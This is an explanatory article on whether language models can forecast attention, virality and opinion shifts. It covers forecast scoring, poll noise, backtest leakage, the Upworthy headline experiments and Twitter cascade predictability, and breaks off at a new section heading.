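# Can language models forecast mass attention and shifts in public sympathy?

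## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text records people's reactions, in sources such as comment threads, reviews, news reports and write-ups of polls. Researchers have therefore tried to use these models to forecast how a mass audience will react to something new. They might forecast which headline readers will click, which post will spread, what share of voters will like a candidate next month, or which side in a war the public will feel for. Publishers, advertisers and pollsters could use such forecasts in their ordinary work, and a propagandist could use good ones to test a message without showing it to anybody.

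How well the models do depends heavily on which of these targets a study used and what it compared the models with. The same model can forecast one target very well and another too poorly to be useful.

### Attention, opinion and tone

Attention is how many people see, click, share, search for or watch something. If a news site shows a headline to 10,000 people and 120 of them click, the 1.2% click rate is a measure of attention. Skill at predicting one measure of attention does not carry over well to others. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained the same small model on several kinds of audience record. On 200 new short videos, it was right about likes per view 78% of the time, twenty points better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which they prompted but did not train. It had no clear lead on news clicks once Sonnet was given the reader's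 earlier clicks. No method that used text alone predicted watch time much better than chance.

An item is viral if it spreads from person to person and reaches far more people than most comparable items. A joke that friends forward to friends until half the country has seen it is viral. More than 100 million people watch the Super Bowl, but it isn't viral because they all get it from one source. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter, which are chains of reshares that start from one post. For each cascade, they computed the average number of steps between any two people who had posted the item. A pure broadcast scores about 2, since any two receivers connect through the source, and long branching chains score higher. The score had little to do with how many reshares the item got. Large audiences came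 mostly from one large broadcast, so someone who correctly forecasts a large audience has not necessarily forecast virality.

An opinion level is the share of a population that holds a view at one time, and an opinion shift is the change in that share between two times. If 44% of a city approves of the mayor in May and 50% approves in June, each percentage is a level and the six-point increase is a shift. A model can get levels right because it has learned from old polls, but that knowledge does not help it predict the next shift.

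Public sympathy is which person, group or side the public feels for or sides with. In a hospital strike, it is whether people side with the nurses or the management, and donations to the strike fund would measure this as well as a survey would. The polling company Gallup has long asked Americans, "are your sympathies more with the Israelis or more with the Palestinians?", as quoted in JNS's news agency report *Americans more sympathetic to Palestinians than Israelis for first time* (2026). In Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (2026), 41% chose the Palestinians and 36% the Israelis, compared with 33% and 46% a year earlier. In the same poll, 46% had a favorable view of Israel and only 37% of the Palestinian Territories, while support for a Palestinian state was 57%, barely changed from 55%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the change in sympathy would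 therefore have been wrong to infer that Americans viewed the Palestinian Territories more favorably than Israel, or that support for a Palestinian state had risen much.

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of what people write, usually scored by software. It is easy to measure, but it often differs from opinion. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) examined a set of hand-labelled tweets in which only about 35% of those in favor of their target were positive in tone. Using human readers to judge opinion does not fully solve the problem. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared the positions that annotators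 read into 1,129 people's Twitter posts with the same people's survey answers, and the two often disagreed.

However, Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016), in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter*, found that suitably filtered Twitter sentiment anticipated President Obama's job approval by three months. The findings are compatible, since tone can mislead about many individual authors and still rise and fall with approval in the aggregate. But forecasters have to check that link against surveys for each new topic.

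The volume of reaction is also an unreliable guide to support. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted 798 Reddit posts about data centers into 246 against, 96 in favor and 456 with no position. Posts against drew far more upvotes and comments than posts in favor, but the proportion of votes that were upvotes hardly differed. These counts don't measure how many people in the country oppose data centers.

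### Getting a forecast out of a model

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for one. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a record of near-daily queries during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt told each model to "Predict how the following multiple-choice, exit poll question will be answered" and to put a percentage on every option. On September 23, 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Kamala Harris 42% favorable, 51% unfavorable and 7% no answer, with a note that this assumed a slight improvement on current polls.

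A researcher can instead have the model play many people and count the answers. A prompt might begin "You are a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio", followed by a survey question. A few thousand such prompts, with ages, parties and places varied to match the population, produce what is called a silicon sample. Early studies checked this method against real survey answers. It can also be used for attention. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) had ten invented readers each rate three times, from 0 to 1, how likely they were to click on a headline, and averaged the ratings. For comparison, he collected thirty ratings from a prompt describing only a generic reader. Without this comparison, the panel could seem to predict well merely because an average of thirty ratings is steadier than a single rating.

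Both methods use the model as its developer released it, and Jung and An call a model used this way "asked". Their alternative is a "grounded" model, which they fine-tune (train further) on records of what audiences did. For headlines, the model takes the text and assigns probabilities to "click" and "skip". Training fits these predictions to the clicks each headline received, with a separate term for each article so that the story's own appeal isn't attributed to the headline. They fine-tune the model because of an old problem in market research, which is that people may dislike click-bait and click it anyway. A model trained mostly on what people say about themselves may reproduce the stated dislike instead of predicting the clicks.

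The fourth method is a social simulation, in which many language-model agents read, post and react to one another, and the forecast is the population's final state. In principle, this is the only one of the four methods that directly represents influence between people, but it also has more ways to go wrong. In the agent societies of *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), the rate at which agents gave to partners they knew nothing about moved from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, as the model was updated under the same name. Some comparisons between conditions kept their direction across those updates. Such changes would therefore be more of a problem for forecasting the level of an opinion than for forecasting which of two messages does better.

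The accuracy and usefulness of a forecast depend partly on when it is made. An ex-ante forecast is made before the item is published or the event begins. An early-data forecast uses data from the first minutes or hours of spread. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) calls the second kind "peeking" and compares it to predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend. Peeking is generally more accurate, because items that spread well early tend to keep spreading. It is useful to a marketer who can still put money behind a post that has taken off, but it doesn't help anyone write the post. That requires a forecast based on features known in advance, which is much harder. Even with unusually rich Twitter data, Martin and colleagues could explain less than half the variation in cascade size.

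### Measuring the miss

When the forecast is a quantity, such as the share of people who will approve of the mayor in June, the mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so one large miss counts more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Four misses of 3 points each give 3 on both measures. Misses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points also have a mean absolute error of 3, but their root-mean-square error is about 4.6. The root-mean-square error is therefore better at exposing a model that is accurate only until public opinion suddenly shifts.

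R-squared compares the model with a forecaster who always guesses the average of all the outcomes:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared misses) / (sum of squared misses from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The score overstates a forecast's skill when the things being forecast already differ widely. If thirty governors have approval ratings between 30% and 70%, copying last month's ratings will usually score close to 1, even though it gives no information about who is rising.

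The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Forecasting 0.5 for every event scores 0.25.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If an event happens at a rate b, always forecasting b earns an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-toss questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Virality is an extreme case, since Goel and colleagues found that only about one item in a thousand became even moderately popular and about one in a million went viral. A forecaster who gives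 every post a one-in-a-thousand chance of moderate popularity will score about 0.001, which looks excellent but doesn't help identify which posts will become popular. The Brier skill score instead measures improvement over a forecaster who knows only how often the event usually happens. *Change My View?* (2026) uses it to score forecasts of whether people will change their minds in an online argument.

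Forecasters can also be judged on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen. Judging this takes many forecasts, since a single miss at 0.7 doesn't show poor calibration. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to win. Another forecast gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 about 0.5% each. If one of the five wins, this forecast is worse calibrated but clearly more useful, and it has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099). Martin and colleagues discuss an earlier Twitter model with a similar limitation. Its predictions matched actual cascade sizes almost perfectly on average (R² of 0.98), but it explained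 only about a third of the variation between individual cascades.

### The forecast that nothing will change

Opinion moves slowly most of the time, so the obvious rival to any opinion forecast is the no-change baseline, the forecast that the next value will equal the last one measured. Suppose the mayor's last approval poll was 44, a model forecasts 47, and the next poll comes in at 50. The model missed by 3 points and the baseline by 6. Its skill over no change is

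1 − 3/6 = 0.5

meaning that it removed half of the baseline's error. A skill of 0 means the model added nothing to the last poll, and a negative skill means that a reader would have done better to ignore it.

Now take a model that only ever repeats the last poll, and give it a quiet stretch: 44, 45, 44, 44, 45, 44. Its five misses are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, a mean absolute error of 0.8 points. Presented alone, that is a model which predicts public opinion to within a point. Its skill is zero by construction, and when the next poll comes in at 50 it misses by 6. Much depends, then, on whether a test period contained any movement. (The ratio also breaks down for a single month in which the poll did not move, since it divides by zero. Skill should come from the average errors over the whole period.)

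A model asked for a forecast can end up relying on the no-change baseline without anyone intending it. The Claude answer about Harris started from current polls and added a small adjustment. That is a sensible way to forecast, but the model contributed only the adjustment, and we can tell how much it helped, if at all, only by comparing the forecast with the no-change baseline.

### How much of a shift a poll can show

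The outcome is also uncertain, because a poll measures only a sample of the public. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of error, about 3 points. The difference between two such polls includes the sampling error of both, so its standard error is √2 times larger, about 2.2 points. If public opinion has not changed, the two polls will differ by less than 4.4 points about 95% of the time, so an observed shift smaller than that cannot be distinguished from noise.

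The mayor's 6-point rise meets the threshold. The model's score is less certain because the final poll has a 3-point margin of error, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 47 to 53. The model forecast 47, so its error could be anywhere from 0 to 6 points.

In practice, the threshold for detecting a shift is often higher. Pollsters weight responses to correct for people who are hard to reach, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that this widens the margin. It gives a margin of 8 points for a subgroup of 160 people, so by the same arithmetic a shift within that subgroup would have to exceed about 11 points. Changes in a candidate's lead are noisier still, because a respondent one side gains by chance is often one the other side loses. In Pew's example, a lead grows from 5 points to 8, but the margin of error on that 3-point change is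 8 points. Pew advises trusting a run of polls that move the same way over any single pair.

JNS reports that Gallup's sympathy poll sampled 1,001 adults. If the 2025 poll was about as large, the 10-point fall in sympathy for the Israelis and the 8-point rise for the Palestinians are both well outside sampling noise. The 2-point rise in support for a Palestinian state is well within it, and the Palestinians' 5-point lead in sympathy is also within it, as Gallup acknowledges.

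Noise in polls can also inflate skill scores. The no-change baseline repeats the last poll, including its error. Averaging the last ten polls reduces that error, so while public opinion is stable, a forecaster who does this can earn a skill approaching 0.3 (1 − 1/√2, for polls of equal size) without foreseeing anything. A modest positive skill on noisy polls may therefore come from smoothing. A running average is a fairer baseline whenever there are enough polls to compute one.

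### Leakage

Scoring a forecast assumes that the forecaster did not already know the outcome. Most tests of language models are backtests, in which the researcher picks past events, tells the model to forecast them from some earlier date, and scores the forecasts immediately. A backtest has leakage if the model could have seen the outcome in training or through search. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of US Federal Reserve statements. If a model's training text includes commentary from 2022, it does not have to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation is about to rise.

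*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the model's training from leakage through the material supplied with the question. Search engines are a serious source of the second kind. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages on the city's virology institute appeared prominently, presumably because the engine's ranking reflects what became important later. The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a researcher in 2025 includes an old question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 and can already score it, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner.

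Leaked information can improve a model's backtest score even if the model hasn't memorized the outcome. If a model without leakage would have given a 0.6 probability to an event that happened, its Brier score would be 0.16. If a vague trace of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 0.8, the score drops to 0.04, a three-quarters reduction in error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this as a general rule for leaks that pull a forecast toward the truth. According to the paper, leakage inflates apparent accuracy most when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training text covered it heavily. Viral hits and sudden swings in sympathy fit that description rather well, so backtests deserve more suspicion here than in, say, routine economic series.

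The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors read as leakage, because a model has more information about the months close to its cutoff. Their remedy requires an outside reference, either a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff or a similar model whose training ended earlier.

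The cleaner solution is to ask about things that have not happened yet and wait for the outcome. The wait may be a day for a post, but it is months for an election, and by then people may have moved on to a different model from the one being tested.

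## Which headline gets more clicks: the Upworthy experiments

To test whether a model can predict attention from text, researchers need cases in which only the text differs. The largest public collection of such cases comes from Upworthy, an American publisher founded in 2012 that built its audience on catchy headlines. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes an early success in which the founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...", and the video attracted 17 million views.

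Upworthy soon did this routinely. Its editors wrote several headlines for an article, sometimes with different images, and the website showed each visitor one version at random and recorded whether they clicked. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The website showed the versions 538 million times, and visitors clicked 8.2 million times, a rate of about 1.5%.

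Outside an experiment, a headline can do well because it ran on a busy evening or because the story was good. In an Upworthy test, visitors are randomly assigned to see different headlines for the same article. Each version gets about 3,500 visitors, which makes the groups very similar. If the image is also the same, a clear gap in click rates almost certainly comes from the wording.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that a caching error had probably stopped the website from randomizing properly between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. The error may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of those in the archive, and they advise researchers to leave those months out of causal analyses. Editors also watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, so some of the recorded winners were probably ahead only by luck.

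### The same model, asked and grounded

Jung and An based their main comparison on this archive. They dropped the faulty months and kept headlines that shared an article, an image and a lead paragraph. From each test they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, provided the difference was statistically significant. Tests before October 1, 2014 supplied 4,928 pairs for training, and later tests supplied 2,892 pairs for evaluation. Splitting by date is stricter than splitting at random, because Upworthy sometimes retested the same headlines and a random split could put copies in both the training and evaluation sets.

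Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with eight billion parameters, to imagine scrolling through a social media feed and say which of the two headlines it would click. It picked the winner in 53.7% of the test pairs; random guessing would get 50%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger commercial model, got 72.1% when asked which headline had the higher click rate. Jung and An then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the click records from the training period, and it got 86.5%.

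More elaborate prompting did not close the gap. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus reached 73.7% with extended reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, compared with 70.2% for a single quick answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 62.8% to 71.2% on the full test when each question included ten similar pairs and their real winners. A grounded model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%. Even a simple statistical classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in each headline reached 69.4% after training on the same clicks, not far behind Opus.

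Records of what Upworthy's readers had clicked therefore mattered more than the model's power, but many records were needed. The grounded 8B model's accuracy fell to 77.8% with a random quarter of the training tests (about 1,900), and was 84.5% with half of them. Someone with a good language model but no archive of experiments could only ask the model to pick the winner. Stronger models are better at this (Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller relative of Opus, got only 60.3% on the 600 pairs), so the gap could narrow.

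### How a model learns from clicks

One test pair comes from an article about Batman. The headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%. The alternative, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", had a click rate of 0.27%. Qwen3-8B and Opus picked the second headline, and the grounded model picked the first.

Jung and An compared two main ways of training on such results. The pair-level objective, which produced the 86.5%, shows the model up to eight headlines from a test, labelled A, B and so on, and asks which one readers clicked the most. It then compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters with each headline's share of the click rates. If headline j had cⱼ clicks from nⱼ showings, its share is

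qⱼ = (cⱼ / nⱼ) / Σₖ (cₖ / nₖ)

For the Batman pair, the shares are 1.20/1.47 = 0.82 and 0.27/1.47 = 0.18. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to headline j. This loss, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities equal the shares. If the Batman pair were a training example, a model that gave each headline 0.5 would have a loss of 0.22. A model that gave the winner 0.9 would have a loss of only 0.03, but that is still above zero because it overstates the winner's lead. The model therefore learns how much better one headline did, and not only which one won.

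The count-level objective is the click-or-skip method described earlier. It scores each headline separately, and the score ℓ is the log-odds the model gives to "click" over "skip". The predicted click rate is

rⱼ = σ(α + ℓⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where α stands for the appeal of the article and is the same for all its headlines. Training makes the recorded clicks as likely as possible by raising

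Σⱼ [cⱼ log rⱼ + (nⱼ − cⱼ) log(1 − rⱼ)]

In log-odds, a click rate of 1.20% is −4.41 and a rate of 0.27% is −5.91. To fit the Batman pair exactly, the model has to score the first headline 1.5 higher than the second, and α accounts for the remainder. If both click rates had been twice as high, α would have been higher and the difference of 1.5 would have hardly changed.

Jung and An had hoped that the count-level objective would do better. It got 87.4%, but the 95% interval for its advantage ran from −0.2 to +2.0 points, so it failed the criterion they had set in advance. This is not very surprising, because the two objectives are nearly equivalent mathematically when click rates are around 1%. The main difference is that the count-level version gives more weight to tests with more clicks.

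### Why asking falls short

The losing Batman headline ends with a question. Jung and An selected the pair to illustrate this, so it is not a typical example, but across the test set, headlines with a question mark also tended to lose to headlines without one. The correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17. For Qwen3-8B's picks, the correlation was +0.08, so the model favored question headlines. For Opus's picks, it was −0.07, in the same direction as readers' clicks but less than half as strong. After Qwen3-8B was trained on clicks, its picks with the original prompt had a correlation of −0.17, matching the readers.

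Jung and An's explanation is the one given earlier, that models, when asked, reproduce what people say they like. One of their follow-up tests fits this explanation. Sonnet, Haiku and another version of Qwen3-8B were all 2.5 to 10.3 points less accurate when told to choose as a reader than when asked which headline had the higher click rate.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Jung and An did not survey anyone, so they don't know whether readers would have said they preferred question headlines. Qwen3-8B also favored those headlines when asked about click rates, which looks more like a mistaken prediction than a repetition of what readers say they prefer. Some of the errors come from inconsistent answers. Even when asked about click rates, Sonnet changed its answer on 28% of pairs when the order of the two headlines was swapped. It was right on 75% of the pairs where its answer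 stayed the same.

Describing specific readers to a model made its headline picks less accurate in Maiorano's study of 190 Upworthy tests with a clear winner. The study compared the panel of ten invented readers with the generic reader, both described earlier. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel picked the winning headline 39.1% of the time and the generic reader 54.8%. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. The generic reader still led by 11 and 22 points after Maiorano removed the months with faulty randomization. The study does not identify why the panel did worse, and the result may not carry over to other settings, since a looser comparison on Reddit posts favored the panel.

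Jung and An tried a more careful version. They based eight personas on groups of training pairs and fitted the personas' weights to real clicks. This version got 71.0% on the 600 pairs, about the same as Opus without personas. The grounded model got 87.0% on the same pairs.

### Picking the best of several headlines

An editor's task is harder than choosing between the headlines in these pairs. Upworthy usually tested four or five headlines at once, and many of them performed about equally well. Only 67% of the experiments in Jung and An's test period contained a pair whose results differed clearly enough to include. When the same grounded model had to pick the best headline in each test, including the close ones, it was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing.

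*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) found something similar on 17,681 headline tests, using older models and a random split. Random guessing would have picked the best headline 33.0% of the time. GPT-4 reached 37.9% when asked directly and 40.0% with two solved examples. Labelling the examples with wrong answers made little difference (38.8%), which suggests GPT-4 learned little about readers from them. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3 with eight billion parameters reached 46.9%. People shown pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates did no better than guessing, so models that look weak here may still be better than an ordinary reader.

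Ye and colleagues concluded that these predictions could not replace experiments but could give them a head start. Their algorithm treats a prediction as if it came from some number of earlier visitors. If a model predicts a click rate of μ and the algorithm values that prediction at m visitors, then after n real visitors and c real clicks its estimate is

(c + mμ) / (n + m)

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 1.2% and m is 1,000. The algorithm starts as if 1,000 visitors had already clicked 12 times. If the first 500 real visitors click 3 times, the estimate falls to 15/1,500, or 1.0%. The algorithm then adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as data come in. It also calculates a total from the real clicks alone and uses the lower of the two totals, which guards against predictions that are far too high. The next visitor sees the headline with the highest resulting total.

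They simulated this on the Upworthy data. When there were few visitors, both the combined method and the model's predictions alone earned 8–9% more clicks than an ordinary test followed by a switch to the winner. With more visitors, the combined method earned 4–5% more clicks than either alternative. The forecast was most useful when there was little time to experiment, which is common in news.

### Using a model in place of readers

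Some companies would like to run experiments on a model instead of on readers. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify examined when this would give the right answer. They asked whether a model can recover a treatment effect, in this case the average change in click rate from phrasing a headline as a question, rather than whether it can pick the winning headline.

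The researchers found 417 properly randomized Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predict the click rate of every headline ten times and averaged the predictions. In the averaged predictions, the question lowered the click rate by only 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect. GPT-4o mini got the direction right, as Opus did, but a publisher who relied on its estimate would have badly underestimated how much questions reduce clicks.

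The proposed remedy is calibration. A second statistical model, fitted to past tests with real readers, estimates actual click rates from the predictions, the headline's length, the week and the number of versions in the test. It is then used to correct the predictions for new headlines. With the two most flexible correction methods, the estimated effects were 0.079 and 0.072 points. Persson and colleagues say this closes the gap, in the sense that the remaining difference is within sampling error. But the corrected estimates are only 68% and 62% of the human effect, and 417 tests are too few to tell whether the remaining shortfall is real.

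Calibration depends on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the model's prediction captures the treatment's whole effect on clicks. Once we know the prediction and the other recorded facts about a headline, learning that it is a question should not change our estimate of its click rate. If a model consistently underestimates how much a question mark reduces clicks, as Jung and An's results suggest, its raw predictions tend to violate this assumption. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between predictions and clicks is the same for new readers as for old ones.

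Past experiments can disprove surrogacy but can't show that it will hold for a new kind of message. Persson and colleagues therefore describe tests on models as "correct only by assumption", whereas tests on people are correct by design. The assumptions are hardest to defend for messages unlike any tried before, and a forecast would save the most work for those same messages.

### Likes, news and watch time

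Training on behavior also helps models predict which tweets will get more likes. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but clearly different numbers of likes. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on like counts picked the more popular tweet 77.3% of the time for brands it had not seen. GPT-4o, given ten examples, did so 61.9% of the time on the same brands.

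These pairs are weaker evidence than Upworthy's because nobody randomized them. One tweet may have gone out on a better day, or Twitter's algorithm may have promoted it more. Singh and colleagues at Adobe call the skill persuasiveness, but a like doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Jung and An's results for other kinds of behavior, mentioned earlier, come from three more datasets: news clicks on Microsoft's MSN, likes per view on a Chinese short-video platform, and whether people watched videos for a long time on the Chinese app Kuaishou. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Sonnet, which they prompted without further training, and from Qwen3-8B, which they trained on each kind of record.

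| What the model had to predict | Guessing | Asked | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| News click, from headlines alone | 22 | 28.7 | 31.0 |
| News click, with the reader's earlier clicks | 22 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Likes per view, from title and category | 50 | 59.0 | 68.0 |
| Likes per view, with a description of four frames | 50 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| Long watch, from captions alone | 50 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| Long watch, with the viewer's history | 50 | 59.4 | 56.1 |

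The differences make sense given what people were reacting to. Upworthy visitors decided whether to click from a headline and an image, and the image was the same for both versions. A video's caption gives little idea of whether the video is worth watching to the end. Adding descriptions of four frames from the video raised the grounded model's accuracy on likes by ten points but didn't help Sonnet, which had no record of how viewers had responded to similar scenes.

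Knowing who was reading mattered more for news. In an initial sample, giving the models a list of up to ten headlines the reader had clicked before improved both by about nine points. On watch time, the viewer's history helped Sonnet but not the grounded model, perhaps because the grounded model was never trained to use it.

The likes result also needs some caution. On an earlier sample of 942 videos, a regression using only video length got 68.6%, close to the grounded model's 71.8% from title and category. A recommendation system also determined who saw the videos and the news stories, so a model trained on those records may partly have learned what the system promotes.

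### How far the headline result can be trusted

The Upworthy data are more than a decade old and come from a single publisher. Within the archive, tastes seem to have changed slowly. When Jung and An trained a simple classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluated it on tests from 2015, it lost 3.3 points, 1.9 of them because it had less training data. But Facebook later changed its rankings to show less clickbait, and readers have since seen many imitations of Upworthy's style. Ye and colleagues advise firms to retrain on recent data for this reason. The 86.5% therefore doesn't estimate how well the same model would do with readers today.

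Leakage is possible because the archive is public and Upworthy published the winning headlines. Jung and An gave Qwen3-8B the first half of 600 headlines and asked it to finish them. It completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. This makes simple memorization unlikely, although training could still draw on partial memorization. They did not run this check on Opus, which was told in the prompt that the headlines came from Upworthy. Any leakage would have raised the score Opus got when asked directly, so it can't explain why the grounded model did better.

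The prompt may also have put Opus at a slight disadvantage. It said that Upworthy had shown the headlines to Facebook users, but according to Matias and colleagues, Upworthy ran the tests on its own pages. Much of the audience came from social media, so the mistake may not have mattered much.

Jung and An both work for a company, Sigmine, and nobody else has yet repeated their exact comparison. They planned the test of their two training objectives in advance and report that the one they preferred failed, but they chose some of the comparisons with models that were simply asked to pick a headline after seeing early results. Ye and colleagues, who work at universities, also reached the basic finding that training a model on clicks works better than just asking it.

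Finally, Upworthy's tests recorded whether visitors opened an article, but not whether they then shared it. Upworthy's growth depended on sharing, and at its peak people shared its articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Whether someone shares an article also depends on what they think of it after reading and on who is likely to see it. A model trained on these clicks has no information about either.

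## How far a post will spread: cascades on Twitter, Reddit and other platforms

The Upworthy tests kept the article and the audience the same and changed only the headline. On a social network, far more varies from post to post. How widely a post is shared depends on what it says, who posts it, how many followers they have, what else is in the news and whether the first few readers pass it on. An author can know only some of this in advance. How well could anyone forecast a post's spread, even with perfect information about it at the moment it goes out?

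### Skill and luck

Martin and colleagues approached this by dividing a post's success into skill and luck. Skill, in their broad sense, covers every stable property of the post and its author that affects how well it does, including the appeal of the content and the size of the author's following. Luck is the randomness left over. If q is a post's skill, its success is

S = f(q) + ε

where f(q) is the average success of posts with that much skill and ε is luck. The share of the variation that comes from luck is then

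F = (average variance of S among posts with the same q) / (variance of S among all posts)

Suppose retweet counts have a variance of 100 across all posts and an average variance of 60 among posts of equal skill. Then F, the share of variance due to luck, is 0.6. Forecasters who knew every post's skill exactly would predict f(q), the average count for posts of that skill, and miss only because of luck, so their R² would be 1 − F, or 0.4. Real forecasters know less, so their 1 − R² includes error from both luck and ignorance. Much of the argument about whether virality is predictable is about how much of that error comes from each.

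To test how well a real model could predict cascades, Martin and colleagues collected 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, all linking to 100 popular English-language websites. Fewer than 3% of the cascades reached ten retweets. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last week, using only information available before each tweet was posted.

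A model using only facts about a tweet's content explained almost none of the variation in how far tweets spread. Its R-squared stayed well below 0.05, even when it included how many retweets the same link had received before. Adding follower counts and other basic facts about the author raised R-squared to nearly 0.2. Adding the author's average retweets on up to 200 earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on a subset of tweets for which every feature was available. The best earlier model had reached about 0.34. The author's past average alone did almost as well as all the features combined.

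A model that relies on an author's record gives all of that author's drafts nearly the same forecast, so it is little help in deciding what to write. The content features were also crude. They included the website, a subject category, a spam score and a topic inferred from words in the link's title, and nothing in the model captured what a person would understand from reading the post. The low score for content therefore applies only to those features, and a model that processes the text better might predict more from it. Training on likes helped a model pick the more popular of two similar tweets, as described earlier, which suggests that the text does contain useful information for prediction.

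### How a small error lowers the ceiling

Each real tweet spreads only once, so nobody can observe how differently it might have spread. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated cascades on a network of 7 million users with Twitter-like follower counts. In each cascade, every user who shared the post had a fixed chance of passing it to each follower. The researchers summarized a post's contagiousness as R₀, the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. They ran 1,000 cascades that differed only by chance for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R₀, or 8 billion cascades in all.

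When every post had the same R₀, set to match Twitter's average cascade size, a forecaster who knew R₀ and the starting user could reach an R-squared of 0.93. When R₀ varied between posts by 15% around an average of 0.2, the best possible R-squared fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's R₀ exactly.

Adding a known difference in contagiousness between posts can make their spread harder to predict, because more contagious posts also spread more erratically. In the simplest model, each sharer produces a random (Poisson) number of new sharers, with mean R₀. The average cascade then contains 1/(1 − R₀) people, and the variance of its size is R₀/(1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the average from 1.4 people to 2.5, and the variance from 0.9 to 9.4. A few highly contagious posts can therefore add much more random variation than predictable variation to the total.

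Real forecasters would also have to estimate R₀. In another set of simulations, every post had an R₀ of 0.3, but the forecaster saw only a noisy estimate. As the typical error grew from 20% to 30% of the true value, R-squared fell from 0.8 to below 0.6. Probably no one could estimate a post's contagiousness that precisely before it is published.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably not far from the R-squared of 0.48 they achieved. The simulations make this plausible but don't establish it, because the simulated network never changed and had no recommendation algorithm or breaking news. R-squared can also be affected more by one enormous cascade than by thousands of ordinary ones, and enormous cascades are a normal feature of these data. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes fitted curves for popular Twitter hashtags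 and Weibo posts, which imply that items twice as large are about half as common. A model that badly misjudges the largest cascades might therefore have a low R-squared and still rank most posts fairly well.

### The same songs in eight worlds

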